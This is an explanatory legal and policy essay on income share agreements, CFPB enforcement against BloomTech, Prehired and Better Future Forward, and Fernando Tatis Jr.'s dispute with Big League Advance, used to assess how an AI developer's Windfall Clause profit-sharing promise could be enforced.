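Better Future Forward, a non-profit organisation in Virginia, advanced students up to $35,000 and told them in capital letters that its contracts were not loans. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2021), a student with one of the larger contracts paid a share of her income until she reached a payment cap or 20 years had passed. The cap started at 110% of the money advanced and grew by 4.5% a year, like a loan accruing interest. A student who received $10,000 and paid everything off a year later would have owed $11,495, compared with $10,450 without the extra 10%. The CFPB treated the extra 10% as an illegal charge for repaying early.

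The growing cap made these contracts look very much like loans, but a provider could not avoid the CFPB's finding by making its ISA look less like one. The CFPB reached the same conclusion about the organisation's older contracts, which had no growing cap and usually ended once a student had met her obligations for 96 or 144 months.

Better Future Forward had to remove the extra 10% from existing contracts, give students the missing figures and stop telling them that they had no debt. The CFPB did not fine it, citing its good faith and co-operation. Better Future Forward (2021) described the order as an agreement about disclosure, which is fair, since its students still owed a share of their income. The order was the first in which a federal agency found that ISAs were credit. Shortly before, California's financial regulator had decided that another provider's ISAs were student loans and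 required a licence, according to the National Law Review (2021).

### Prehired, 2023

Prehired sold a 12-week online course for software salespeople and promised them "six-figure salaries". According to the CFPB's page for former students, those who could not pay the price of up to $30,000 agreed to pay 12.5% to 16% of their gross income for four to eight years, or until they had paid $30,000. Prehired said they would pay nothing until they had a job with a salary of at least $60,000. The CFPB and eleven states alleged that the small print required graduates to pay even if they never found one.

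They also accused two affiliated companies of pressing students to replace their ISAs with "settlement agreements" that were worse for them. One of these companies sued students in Delaware, far from where they lived. Probably few students found it worthwhile to defend a case there.

Prehired was already bankrupt when the CFPB and the states sued in July 2023. The case ended that November in a settlement, and the CFPB announced more than $30 million in relief. Nearly $27 million of that was Prehired's own valuation of the contracts that the settlement cancelled, and its students might never have paid that much. The cash refunds came to $4,248,249.30, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order as to Debtors Prehired, LLC* (2023). This was the $3.8 million that students had paid, plus interest at 6%.

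The refund was only an unsecured claim on companies that had run out of money. Prehired's fine was only $1, but it allowed the CFPB to compensate the students from a fund of penalties it collects from companies that break the law. Quinn, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *CFS Bites of the Month* that the CFPB finalized its plan for the payments in May 2024 but had sent nothing almost a year later, when state officials complained. Payments began on 27 May 2025, 18 months after the judgment.

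### BloomTech, 2024

BloomTech, a San Francisco coding school once called Lambda School, signed more than 11,000 ISAs between 2017 and 2023. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024), graduates who earned more than $50,000 in a related job paid 17% of their income for 24 months, up to $30,000. Hey Coach's template uses the same figures. If a graduate missed one payment or failed to report a change in income, the whole $30,000 became due at once.

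For most of this period, BloomTech charged students $20,000 if they paid in advance, while those who finished paying under an ISA paid about $24,000 on average. The CFPB counted the $4,000 difference as a finance charge that BloomTech had hidden. The $24,000 average leaves out graduates who never earned enough to pay, for whom the ISA was much cheaper than paying in advance.

The school also misled students about their chances of finding work. It advertised that 86% of students found jobs within six months, and later that at least 71% did. The figures it gave investors were closer to 50%. For students who graduated in 2020, the rate in the first half of 2021 was about 30%. Its chief executive, Austen Allred, announced that every member of one group had found a job. The group had one member, as he later admitted in a private message.

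BloomTech told students "We don't get paid until you do", but it sold many of their contracts to investors soon after they signed, usually for $7,000 to $10,000 each. It received far more from these sales than from graduates' payments on the contracts it kept.

The prices investors paid fit the private job figures much better than they fit the advertised ones. If 86% of students had paid $24,000 each, the average contract would have brought in about $20,600. At 50% it would have brought in $12,000, and at 30% only $7,200. Investors would have paid somewhat less than these sums because they had to wait for the money and might not receive it. Even so, a student who knew what investors were paying would have had good reason to doubt the advertisements.

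A school that keeps its ISAs loses money when its graduates can't find work. Once it sells the ISAs, the investors bear that loss, and the school earns more by enrolling more students. BloomTech recognised internally that it could make a profit while placing fewer than half of its students in qualifying jobs. The CFPB found the school's conduct deceptive, and also abusive because students had reasonably relied on BloomTech to act in their interests.

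The CFPB cancelled the ISAs of people who had graduated at least a year earlier and paid nothing in the past 12 months. It also removed the finance charge for many others who did not have a qualifying job paying more than $70,000. Neither remedy covered contracts that BloomTech had sold, and BloomTech had left out the Holder Rule notice that would have helped those students resist the buyers' demands for payment.

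The CFPB fined BloomTech $64,235 and Allred $100,000. Each would have owed $5 million if the CFPB had not accepted that they couldn't afford it. The order banned BloomTech permanently from consumer lending and Allred from student lending for ten years. They settled without admitting or denying the findings, as Better Future Forward had done. So no judge in any of the three cases has ruled, after hearing both sides, that an ISA is a loan.

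### The case for the providers

Providers mainly argue that ISAs move risk from students to investors. Under Better Future Forward's larger contracts, a graduate who never earned enough to owe payments would have paid nothing for 20 years and owed nothing after that. If a provider has to call this a loan, cautious students may not notice the protection they would value most. Pollack (2025), in *Illinois Passes Landmark Bill Regulating Income Share Agreements*, adds that ISAs can help students who have no credit history or co-signer.

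The rules were also unclear. Lenders must state the cost of credit in advance, which an ISA provider cannot do with a single figure. The CFPB found that Better Future Forward had deceived students by denying that its ISAs were loans, although no federal agency had yet said they were. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB alleges income share agreements are extensions of credit* (2021), from a law firm that advises lenders, called the case "results-oriented". That criticism seems fair, and the CFPB's decision not to impose a fine suggests that the agency partly agreed.

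The argument that an income share agreement (ISA) isn't a loan is much weaker for Prehired and BloomTech. A false job-placement rate misleads students whatever the contract is called, and an ISA protects a graduate from bad luck only if its terms match what the provider promised. One missed payment could cost a BloomTech graduate $30,000, a harsher penalty than most borrowers face on an ordinary loan.

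### New state laws and a federal retreat

In August 2025 Illinois became the first state to pass a law specifically for ISAs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0383* treats them as credit but gives them their own rules. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Illinois Senate Bill Creates Special Rules for Industry* (2025) opposed the bill, calling it a favour to companies with a record of breaking the law, and noted that Better Future Forward had pushed for it for years.

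The law handles disclosure sensibly by requiring providers to show students a table of what they would pay at different incomes, with the annual rate for each. Part of the table for BloomTech's contract might have looked like this, assuming the course cost $20,000 and payments began a year after it started.

| Yearly income | Total paid | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | Nothing | None |
| $60,000 | $20,400 | 1% |
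| $80,000 | $27,200 | 16% |
| $100,000 | $30,000 (the cap) | 23% |

Illinois, however, would not allow this contract. Payments there may not exceed 8% of income, and the annual rate may not exceed 9% or six percentage points above the yield on ten-year government bonds, whichever is higher. A lower limit applies to people who earn up to about $72,000.

A limit on the rate makes ISAs safer for successful graduates but harder to finance, because investors rely on high earners to make up for losses on the rest. Suppose the limit is 10%, and three of every four students repay at that rate after five years while the fourth pays nothing. The investor then earns less than 4% a year overall. Providers could respond by accepting only students who are very likely to earn well, which would exclude many of the people supporters of ISAs want to help.

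Illinois also forbids providers to demand all future payments at once. If a graduate withholds her income records, the provider may charge a $25 fee and bill her on an estimated income. These rules prevent the kind of default that BloomTech's graduates faced. But they make it harder for the provider to collect its full share from a very successful graduate, who may prefer to pay on an estimate rather than reveal what she earns.

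Quinn and colleagues report that Oregon's financial regulator took a different approach in February 2025, when it announced that providers need a licence for ISAs of $50,000 or less that run for more than 60 days. If a provider has no licence, the contract is void, and a company that buys it can't collect either. This rule applies whatever the contract contains, whereas the Holder Rule depends on the school to print a notice, which BloomTech failed to do.

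The CFPB has meanwhile lost interest in the subject. According to its *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025*, the agency closed investigations in markets it no longer considered a priority, including students, and stopped pursuing cases based on new legal theories. It also withdrew a court brief that argued home equity investments are mortgages. In these contracts, an investor pays a homeowner now for a share of the home's future value, so the legal question is similar to the one about ISAs. The Troutman Pepper Locke lawyers were unsure whether the current CFPB would still treat an ISA as credit.

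The CFPB has not formally reversed its position. By December 2025 it had ended some of its orders, but none of the three on ISAs. It withdrew 67 guidance documents that year, including one on private education loans, but that one concerned refinancing federal loans, as Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025) explains. Goodwin's *Student Lending* (2026) reports that state regulators have become more active as federal agencies have withdrawn. An ISA can run for 20 years, so a provider and a student who sign one today can't be sure how regulators will treat it when most of the payments fall due. A promise to share an AI windfall could easily take as long to fall due.

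### What carries over to an AI developer

A Windfall Clause is very unlikely to count as a consumer loan, because nobody advances money to the developer and a company is not a consumer. But as with Better Future Forward, the label a developer chose would not settle the legal status of its promise. If a company called its promise binding but let its directors cancel it, a court would look at the terms. The promise's worth depends on who can sue to enforce it and who can change it.

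Rich promisors can also use recharacterisation to avoid paying. The baseball player Fernando Tatis Jr., who sold a share of his future earnings, has argued that his contract was an illegal loan. A developer facing a $250 billion payment would have a strong incentive to make a similar argument, such as that its promise was only a statement of charitable intent. Drafters can reduce this risk by stating plainly that the company intends to be legally bound and by avoiding terms that suggest otherwise.

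Consumer regulators would be of limited help to the public in a dispute over a Windfall Clause. In all three ISA cases, they protected the promisors, who were students, by reducing or cancelling what they owed. Under a Windfall Clause, the promisor is the strong party, and cancelling the contract would give it what it wanted. The public would need a court to enforce the promise, a remedy the CFPB did not use against the ISA companies.

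BloomTech's sales also suggest caution when an AI company says that it will do well only if everyone does. Suppose investors value a developer at $1 trillion before it has made a profit because they expect enormous profits later. A founder who owns 2% could sell that stake today for $20 billion, while the public would receive nothing under the Windfall Clause until annual profits passed $120 billion. Giving the public's distributor ordinary shares at the start would bring its interests closer to the founder's, because it could sell when the founder did, but the company could then no longer make the promise at almost no cost.

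### Whether deception law could police the promise

The law against deceptive practices doesn't depend on whether a contract is a loan, so it could apply to a developer's public promise to share its profits. In the BloomTech case, the CFPB asked whether a statement was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and whether it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies a similar test to most American businesses, and states have their own laws against deception.

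A company would probably mislead people if it called a promise binding when its directors could cancel it. Proving that the statement was material would be harder. BloomTech's claims concerned the price of a course and the chance of a job afterwards, which matter to almost every student, but few people choose an AI model because of where the developer's profits might go in 2040. The CFPB treated BloomTech's claims as material partly because they were express, so a regulator would have a better case if the company used the promise in its advertising.

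The law is even weaker against a company that sincerely promises to share a windfall and later changes its mind, because the promise was not a lie when the company made it. A regulator would need evidence that the company never intended to pay, or that it kept repeating the promise after deciding not to keep it. A careful company could avoid both problems by announcing well before any windfall that it had dropped the policy.

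Even if a regulator won, the penalty might be far smaller than the windfall payment. BloomTech and Allred faced $5 million each before the CFPB considered what they could afford. A developer with annual profits of $2.4 trillion would owe $250.8 billion under the illustrative formula, so a $5 million penalty would be 0.002% of what it saved by not paying. Regulators would surely ask for more from such a company, but they would normally base refunds on its customers' losses, which might be very small if the customers received the service they paid for.

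Deception law would be most useful early on, because a regulator can challenge a misleading description of the promise before any windfall occurs. It could also require the company to explain who can enforce the promise, whether the directors can cancel it, and at what level of profit the company would start to pay. Goodwill is the main thing a developer receives for signing, and either step would make it harder to earn with an empty promise.

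The FTC began an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. The reported subjects do not include promises to share profits, but the inquiry suggests that the FTC is willing to apply its general powers to AI companies.

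Regulators' willingness to act may not last. The CFPB penalised BloomTech in April 2024 but closed its student investigations the following year. State officials offer some protection against such changes, and Quinn and colleagues note that some state attorneys general took up cases the CFPB had dropped. They could also pursue an AI developer over a misleading promise, though a successful case would be more likely to make the company correct its advertising than share its profits.

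## Collecting from a person who became rich

A university graduate with an ISA rarely owes more than a few tens of thousands of dollars. The baseball player Fernando Tatis Jr. sold a share of his income in 2017 under a contract with no payment cap, and in 2021 he signed a $340 million deal with the San Diego Padres. He stopped paying in 2024, and the investor then had to collect from someone who had the money to resist.

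### Big League Advance's contracts

The investor was Big League Advance (BLA), now called Big League Advantage. Michael Schwimer, a former Philadelphia Phillies pitcher, founded it in 2016 to finance players in the minor leagues, the lower professional leagues where most careers begin. Protect Borrowers' *Big League Loan Sharks* reports average minor league pay of between $20,430 and $36,580 in 2025. In FanGraphs' *The CEO of Big League Advance Makes His Case*, Schwimer recalls refereeing basketball games and babysitting to get by as a minor leaguer.

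BLA pays a player now in return for a percentage of his earnings if he reaches the major leagues. The player chooses the percentage, but he can't negotiate the price. If BLA offers him $50,000 per percentage point, he can have $250,000 for 5% or $500,000 for 10%.

Lawsuits involving two players made the detailed terms public. *Caught Looking! Using K Law to ꓘ Big League Advantage's Unconscionable Contracts* (Salas, 2025) explains that the contracts last 25 years and cover the American majors, the top leagues in Japan and South Korea, and later work in baseball, such as coaching and broadcasting. BLA takes 2.5% of what the player earns from his name and image, and it applies its salary percentage to any share options he receives through baseball. A player who retires within two years for reasons other than injury has to return the advance. After two years, a player who never reaches the majors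 owes nothing.

Tatis was 18 and living in the Dominican Republic when he agreed to give BLA 10% of his baseball earnings over 25 years in exchange for $2 million. He reached the majors in 2019 and began to pay. BLA's share of his 2021 contract with the Padres comes to $34 million, or 17 times the advance. He would also owe a share of any later contract, according to AP's *Padres star Tatis sues Big League Advance*. The claim runs until about 2042, when he will be 43.

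### Why one player must pay for many

Suppose BLA had expected Tatis either to sign a contract like this one or to earn nothing. Before accounting for the delay in payment, BLA would break even if the chance of such a contract were $2 million ÷ $34 million, or about 6%. The Padres contract began four years after the advance and ends 17 years after it. The table discounts the $34 million for this delay, assuming 14 equal yearly payments from 2021 to 2034.

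| Yearly return the investor wants | Value of the $34 million in 2017 | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $34.0 million | 6% |
| 5% | $20.8 million | 10% |
| 10% | $13.4 million | 15% |
| 20% | $6.5 million | 31% |
| 30% | $3.6 million | 56% |

According to Protect Borrowers, Schwimer and his investors once said they expected returns of at least 30% a year for 20 years. Nobody could sensibly have given an 18-year-old minor leaguer a 56% chance of a $340 million contract. Ordinary careers also bring in money (a player who earned $50 million would pay $5 million), but the target still looks very optimistic.

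If Tatis pays in full, BLA will earn about 42% a year on its $2 million, again assuming equal payments. But that is the return on one contract, and most of BLA's contracts lose money. Schwimer told FanGraphs in 2018 that BLA had raised more than $100 million in two years and returned less than $350,000. He also said the company would be "in great shape" if 80% of its investments lost money.

BLA's first fund, which appears to have financed Tatis, spread $26 million over 77 players. His $34 million would more than repay the whole fund. But to investors who want a 10% annual return, it was worth only $13.4 million in 2017, about half of what they put in, so the other 76 players have to supply the rest. The fund would probably do badly if its most successful player permanently stopped paying, so BLA had a strong reason to pursue him.

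Under a payment cap like Purdue's first one, 2.5 times the funding, Tatis would have owed at most $5 million. BLA would then have needed a 40% chance of success to break even, before allowing for delay. Schwimer has said that a limit on the multiple could ruin the business.

Salas objects to such multiples with the example of a player who receives $200,000 for 10% of his earnings. The player makes $5 million in the majors, $5 million from his nickname and $20 million as a coach. Salas calculates that he would owe $3 million, or 15 times the advance. (At the 2.5% rate that the published contracts apply to image income, he would owe about $2.6 million.) The multiple by itself is a weak objection, because it leaves out the players who keep their advances and pay nothing. The coaching income supports a stronger objection, because a young player thinking about the major leagues could easily overlook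 that he is also selling part of his pay as a middle-aged coach.

### Francisco Mejía's lawsuit

Francisco Mejía, a catcher from the Dominican Republic, brought the first well-known challenge to BLA. In 2016 he signed three contracts that gave him $360,000 for 10% of his earnings. In February 2018 he sued in federal court in Delaware, arguing that the contracts were unconscionable, meaning so unfair that a court should refuse to enforce them. In the suit, he projected career earnings of $100 million, which would have brought BLA $10 million (Crasnick 2018, *Padres catcher Francisco Mejia drops lawsuit over earnings cut*).

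Mejía said his mother had been ill and the family needed money for her treatment. He spoke only Spanish and had the equivalent of a ninth-grade education. He alleged that the lawyer supposedly representing him was working for BLA. FanGraphs' *Francisco Mejia, Big League Advance, and "Perry Mason Moments"* also reports an allegation that BLA employees came to his house to collect about $10,000 and threatened to stop him from playing.

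Schwimer denied this account. He said that Mejía had chosen his own lawyers and had come back twice for more money after selling the first 3% for $100,000. After the 2017 season, according to Schwimer, Mejía asked for a fourth deal, in which he would sell one more percentage point for $500,000. He had sold the first ten for an average of $36,000 each. If Schwimer is right, Mejía's asking price had risen almost fourteenfold in about a year. A seller whose prospects improve that quickly is likely to feel cheated by the earlier price, even if it was fair when he accepted it.

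BLA responded with a counterclaim that Mejía had broken a confidentiality clause. In August 2018 he dropped his suit, apologised and agreed to pay part of BLA's legal fees. Schwimer said in FanGraphs' *Michael Schwimer on Francisco Mejia and the Future for Big League Advance* (2018) that the apology and the fees were the terms for settling the counterclaim. He also said BLA had emails in which Mejía's lawyer negotiated BLA's share of his image income down from 6% to 2.5%. An apology made to settle a claim is weak evidence of who was telling the truth, and no judge ruled on whether the contracts were fair.

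Salas argues that Delaware's courts should cancel BLA's contracts with Latin American players. Those courts consider both how the parties reached a bargain and how one-sided its terms are, and strong evidence of unfairness on one count can make up for weak evidence on the other. In 2019 both houses of Delaware's legislature passed a milder remedy, a bill that would have limited such claims to 15% of an athlete's income and ended them with his playing career, but it died without the governor's signature. Tatis would still have owed his 10% under the bill.

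BLA also pursues players who owe far less. It sued Mark Zagunis, who had received $206,661 for 14% of his earnings, and won by default. In June 2025 it sued Franmil Reyes for $404,909 in overdue payments and $298,749 in interest, plus a share of his earnings in Japan that it had not yet calculated. Claims this small may barely cover their legal costs, but hundreds of other players learn from them that BLA will sue.

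### Tatis stops paying

BLA's contract with Tatis required arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides disputes instead of a court. BLA began arbitration in September 2024. Nine months later, Tatis sued in San Diego to have the contract declared void.

Tatis's main argument was that the $2 million was a loan and that BLA had no licence to lend in California. He also accused BLA of failing to disclose an interest rate that reached 90% a year, and of exploiting his youth. According to Times of San Diego (2026), the suit describes a restaurant dinner at which Schwimer and his colleagues talked mainly about quick access to a large sum. Front Office Sports' *Tatis Sues Big League Advance for ‘Predatory’ Future Earnings Deal* (2025) reports that the complaint also refers to a rushed signing and inadequate legal help that BLA had arranged.

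The arbitrator, a retired New York judge named Anthony Carpinello, ruled for BLA. He ordered Tatis to pay:

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Overdue share of earnings | $3,230,837 |
| Interest | $240,515 |
| BLA's legal fees | $250,000 |
| Other costs | $14,349 |
| Total | $3,735,701 |

Press reports date this award from May to October 2025. *San Diego Padres Right Fielder Loses Breach of Contract Arbitration* (Bell, 2025) gives 11 September. This is the most plausible date, because on 24 September BLA asked a court in Washington, D.C., to confirm the award. The overdue sum is 10% of about $32.3 million in earnings, so it covers only part of what Tatis will owe. Protect Borrowers adds the award to the $34 million and says he may owe nearly $38 million, but this seems to count the overdue payments twice.

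Carpinello reasoned that BLA had never lent Tatis anything, since Tatis would have owed nothing if he had failed to reach the majors. According to Front Office Sports' *Arbitrator Says Fernando Tatis Jr. Must Pay Big League Advance Millions*, California's consumer loan rules cover money for personal, family or household purposes, and Carpinello thought the deal could hardly qualify. Protect Borrowers answers that players spend their advances on groceries, rent and relatives' medical bills. That is a good reply for a minor leaguer who receives $50,000, but a $2 million advance looks much more like an investment in a career.

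Tatis asked the San Diego court to set the award aside, and Judge Judy Bae refused on 22 May 2026. Courthouse News' *Tatís strikes out in fight against contract signed as a teen* reports that under California precedent, a party who thinks an entire contract is illegal must object before arbitration begins. Tatis's lawyer replied that he had raised the point as a defence in the arbitration. BLA's lawyer denied this.

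Bae did accept that California law applied, although BLA is a Delaware company and Tatis had signed in the Dominican Republic. According to Front Office Sports' *Padres Star Fernando Tatis on Hook for Millions After Legal Setback* (2026), she reasoned that Tatis had largely performed the contract in California, where he played and made his payments. His lawyers say she also found that BLA could count as a lender. They planned to appeal, and no higher court appears to have ruled yet.

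BLA therefore won without a court deciding whether its contract was legal. Another player who objects in time could still persuade a California judge that the advance is an unlicensed loan. The ruling on California law also matters to anyone drafting a promise to share profits, because a court may apply the law of the place where the money is earned even if the parties intended another.

### What an investor cannot do to a person

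An investor who wins in court still can't make the promisor work. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans involuntary servitude, and American courts don't order people to perform personal services. If Tatis retired tomorrow, BLA would lose its share of the salary he gave up. But he would have to give up $10 of pay to keep $1 from BLA, so the risk is small while he is healthy.

Claimants also have limited access to wages. The simplest way to collect would be a wage assignment, under which an employer sends part of a worker's pay directly to a creditor. A federal rule prevents consumer lenders, with some exceptions, from taking assignments that the borrower can't cancel, and many states have their own restrictions. A claimant with a court judgment can ask for an order making the employer withhold pay, but federal law generally limits this to a quarter of what remains after tax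 and other compulsory deductions. That might not cover a large debt owed by a teacher, but it would come to $2.5 million a year for a player with $10 million left after tax.

Bankruptcy is a more serious danger for investors in less successful players. A court can cancel many debts and let the debtor keep what he earns afterwards. Someone earning $20 million a year would find it difficult to get his debts cancelled, because the court could dismiss a case brought in bad faith or require payments from his income. Most student loans survive bankruptcy unless repaying them would cause undue hardship, but an advance to a baseball player doesn't pay for education and would probably not have that protection. It is less clear what would happen to the remaining years of a 25-year claim.

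In *Student Loan Derivatives* (2016), Leff and Hughes warned that human capital contracts might be hard to enforce in practice and open to legal challenge. Tatis's case supports the warning about legal challenges more than the one about practical enforcement. When a promisor is rich, the limits on garnishing wages hardly matter, and the sum at stake justifies the cost of lawyers.

The legal scholars Shu-Yi Oei and Diane Ring, in *The New “Human Equity” Transactions* (2014), recommend classifying such contracts with a test from corporate tax law that distinguishes lenders from owners. They acknowledge the uncomfortable possibility that the investor owns an interest in a person. BLA's claim is closer to ownership than a capped ISA is, because it has no upper limit, but it gives BLA no say in where Tatis plays.

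Oei and Ring (2015), in *Human Equity?*, argue against a single set of rules for all these contracts. They would compare each contract's economics with those of familiar financial arrangements and regulate it accordingly. This approach would suit BLA's contracts better than an argument over whether they count as "loans". If Tatis's lawyers win that argument, the whole contract is void. A regulator using Oei and Ring's method could require a clear statement of what a star would pay, and forbid claims on coaching income, without cancelling the 10% share of a player's salary.

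### What made the claim collectible

BLA had several advantages that the public would lack under the Windfall Clause.

| Feature | Tatis's contract | Windfall Clause as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Money at signing | $2 million | None |
| Claimant with funds and a motive to sue | An investment fund that depends on a few successes | A distributor that may have no money before the first payment |
| Known income | Widely reported salary | Published accounts if the company is listed, but a disputable profit figure |
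| Arbitration clause | Yes | Possible, if the drafters add one |
| Income that is hard to move | Yes | No |

The $2 million made it harder for Tatis to present himself as the victim of a bad bargain, because it was a fortune for a minor leaguer and he would have kept it if he had failed. A developer that signed for goodwill would have received no such payment, so it could more easily present itself that way.

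The claimant's lack of funds is the easiest weakness to fix. A developer could give the distributor $10 million for legal costs on the day it signed, which is less than 1% of the promise's $1.2 billion expected cost in the earlier example with a 1% chance of a windfall. That would pay for 40 disputes as expensive as BLA's arbitration, though a dispute over hundreds of billions of dollars would cost far more than that arbitration did. The distributor's staff would also need as strong a reason to sue as BLA had, but their pay would probably not depend on winning.

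An arbitration clause would help less than Tatis's case suggests. Arbitration gave BLA an award within about a year, but BLA kept it partly because Tatis objected too late, a mistake that a large AI company's lawyers would be unlikely to make.

No contract can make a company's profits as hard to move as a baseball salary. Very few employers could pay Tatis what the Padres do, and he has to play the games himself, while a company can earn its profits through subsidiaries. Even so, BLA had to claim against Reyes without knowing what he had earned in Japan. A distributor would find it much harder to trace profits through a multinational company.

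The developer would also have more reason to fight than Tatis had. Suppose $30 million of Tatis's $34 million was still unpaid when he stopped, and he thought he had a 10% chance of avoiding it. Trying was then worth $3 million to him. Losing the arbitration cost him about $264,000 in BLA's fees and costs, plus interest and his own legal fees. A company with profits of 2% of GWP would owe about the same share of its income as Tatis does, which would be $250.8 billion a year. If it had only a 1% chance of avoiding one year's payment, it could spend $2 billion on lawyers and still expect to come out ahead.

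## Suing an AI developer that does not pay

An AI developer that signed the Windfall Clause could begin its defence by arguing that it never made a binding contract, because it might have received only goodwill in return. Fernando Tatis Jr., by contrast, could not deny that he had received $2 million for his promise.

### Whether the promise is binding

Courts in common-law countries such as the US and England usually enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, which lawyers call consideration. O'Keefe and colleagues would meet this requirement by giving the distributor duties, such as publicising the company's giving and setting up programmes to spend the money. These duties can be small. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, John Bridge's analysis of the clause, explains that English courts will uphold a very one-sided contract as long as each party provides something of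 value, so a token payment from the distributor would be enough.

An American court could enforce the promise even if the distributor gave nothing in return. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts is a summary of American contract law that judges often follow. Under its general rule, a promise is binding if the promisor should have expected others to rely on it, they did rely on it, and only enforcement can prevent an injustice. Its rule for charitable pledges is easier to meet, because the charity doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the pledge.

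Courts in New York and California are stricter and still require that the charity or someone else acted, or held back from acting, because of the pledge. California's approach matters especially because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up the distributor, or persuading other developers to sign, would satisfy these courts. In a Restatement example that supports their view, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments during a fund-raising campaign and dies after paying two. The donor's estate owes the rest because the university carried on with the campaign.

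This argument is sound, but it works only if the distributor does something. A distributor that existed only on paper until the first payment would have little to show a Californian judge. Under the general rule, a court may also limit the remedy "as justice requires". If the distributor had spent $10 million on staff and offices, the developer could offer to refund that and keep the $250.8 billion it owed. The Restatement's comments discourage courts from cutting charitable pledges in this way, but no court has considered a pledge anywhere near that size. Drafters should therefore make sure the distributor gives real consideration, and treat the rule on charitable pledges as a backup.

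Reliance is the only kind of backup that would fail in England, because nobody there can sue on reliance alone. The developer could instead sign a deed, a formal document that binds the signer even if the other side gives nothing. Bridge suggests using both a deed and consideration, which is something given in return for the promise.

He also warns against the publicity that O'Keefe and colleagues want the distributor to provide. If several developers signed and publicly encouraged their rivals to join them, the UK's competition authority might treat the signings as a coordinated restriction of competition, which would void the agreements. Bridge thinks this is unlikely. But a developer that owed a very large sum might welcome such a ruling, since the fine could not exceed 10% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $4 trillion, the fine would be at most $400 billion, less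 than two annual payments of $250.8 billion.

### Whether shareholders could stop the payment

Even if the directors wanted to pay, shareholders might sue to stop them. American courts rarely second-guess directors who make an informed decision in good faith and have no personal interest in it, a principle known as the business judgment rule. But courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, require a company's gifts to be reasonable, and they use the 10% limit on tax deductions for corporate giving as a guide.

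The Windfall Clause would take more than 10% of a company's profits once they passed about 1.9% of gross world product (GWP), and about 18% if they reached 10% of GWP. In Sullivan v. Hammer, the only Delaware case on the size of corporate gifts, the court found a company's donations to a museum reasonable without deciding whether they came to 7% of its net income, as one side claimed, or 15% to 17%, as the other did. The ruling gives signatories some reason to think a court would uphold their payments.

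O'Keefe and colleagues rely mainly on the low expected cost of the promise at signing, but this argument is weaker if the developer already expects a windfall. Directors would also weaken their position by taking paid jobs with the distributor, because a court might then decide that they had a personal interest in the donation, though an unpaid seat on the distributor's board seems safe.

A shareholder who convinced a judge that the directors should never have signed would still need an injunction, an order forbidding the payment. Before granting one, the judge would consider the harm to other people. Delaware judges are very reluctant to take away an innocent party's contractual rights. In 2012, shareholders of the energy company El Paso challenged its merger with Kinder Morgan. The judge thought the shareholders would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm, but refused to rewrite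 the merger agreement because Kinder Morgan had not agreed to the terms they wanted.

The distributor could expect the same protection only if it was independent of the directors. In a dispute over the cosmetics company Revlon, a Delaware court blocked contractual rights that the board had granted to a friendly bidder, because the bidder had helped the board shut out a rival. A court might treat a distributor run by the developer's executives more like that bidder than like Kinder Morgan.

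The deadline for shareholder lawsuits also protects the promise. Shareholders normally have three years to challenge a breach of the directors' duties, starting when the directors sign the contract, not when the company pays. In Kahn v. Seaboard, shareholders complained in 1990 about a ten-year contract to charter ships that the company had signed in 1986. They argued that each payment was a new wrong, but the court held that any wrong had occurred at signing. If a developer signed the Windfall Clause in December 2026, most challenges filed after December 2029 would be too late, even those from people who bought their shares later. Delaware judges can allow more time in unusual circumstances, and a major change to the clause would probably start a new three-year period for the changed terms.

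English law gives shareholders even less scope to challenge the directors. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a court would overrule the directors only if they had acted in bad faith or made a decision that no reasonable director could have made. For these reasons, a shareholder challenge is one of the smaller threats to the clause, as long as the directors sign early.

### What a court would order

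A distributor that proves a breach still needs a useful remedy. In the most detailed analysis of this problem, Bridge found the remedies in English law so poor that the clause might be practically unenforceable. He wrote the analysis as a law student and shelved the project in 2023. He asked for an experienced barrister to check his work, so his conclusions are a list of serious risks, not settled law.

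The problem is smaller once the windfall has arrived. If the developer's accounts show a profit of $2.4 trillion, the formula gives the amount owed, and Bridge sees no danger that a judge would call the loss speculative. He is concerned about earlier breaches, such as selling an unfinished AI system that the contract required the developer to keep.

The usual remedy is damages, which aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. English courts compensate only for losses that both sides knew at signing were "not unlikely" to follow from a breach. When the loss depends on an event that never happened, the judge estimates how likely the event was, but awards nothing if the chance was only "remote speculation".

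In the earlier example of a system with a 2% chance of earning $5 trillion, a sale costs the distributor an expected $15.4 billion. A judge might accept the 2% estimate and award that sum, or reject it as speculation and award nothing. The distributor would also need the developer's technical records and private messages to prove that the system was so promising, and the developer might have deliberately avoided putting such evidence in writing.

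Bridge expected judges to find it outlandish that an AI company might soon earn 1% of gross world product. That is less of a problem now, because Nvidia's recent profits, annualized, are about a quarter of that level. But a judge who believes some company will earn a windfall may still doubt that the particular system at issue would have produced it.

The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, a court order requiring the developer to do what it promised. English courts grant it only when damages are inadequate, and they may decide that damages are adequate for a promise to pay money. They also refuse it when the promise was a gift, even if the promisor signed a deed. A deed alone therefore makes the promise binding but doesn't entitle the distributor to specific performance, the best remedy, which is another reason for the distributor to provide consideration.

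The objection about money is not decisive. In Beswick v Beswick (1968), a man transferred his coal business to his nephew, who promised to pay the man's widow £5 a week after his death. When the nephew stopped paying, England's highest court ordered him to continue, partly because the man's estate had lost nothing and so could have recovered only token damages. A distributor that passes all its money on to other people could make a similar argument.

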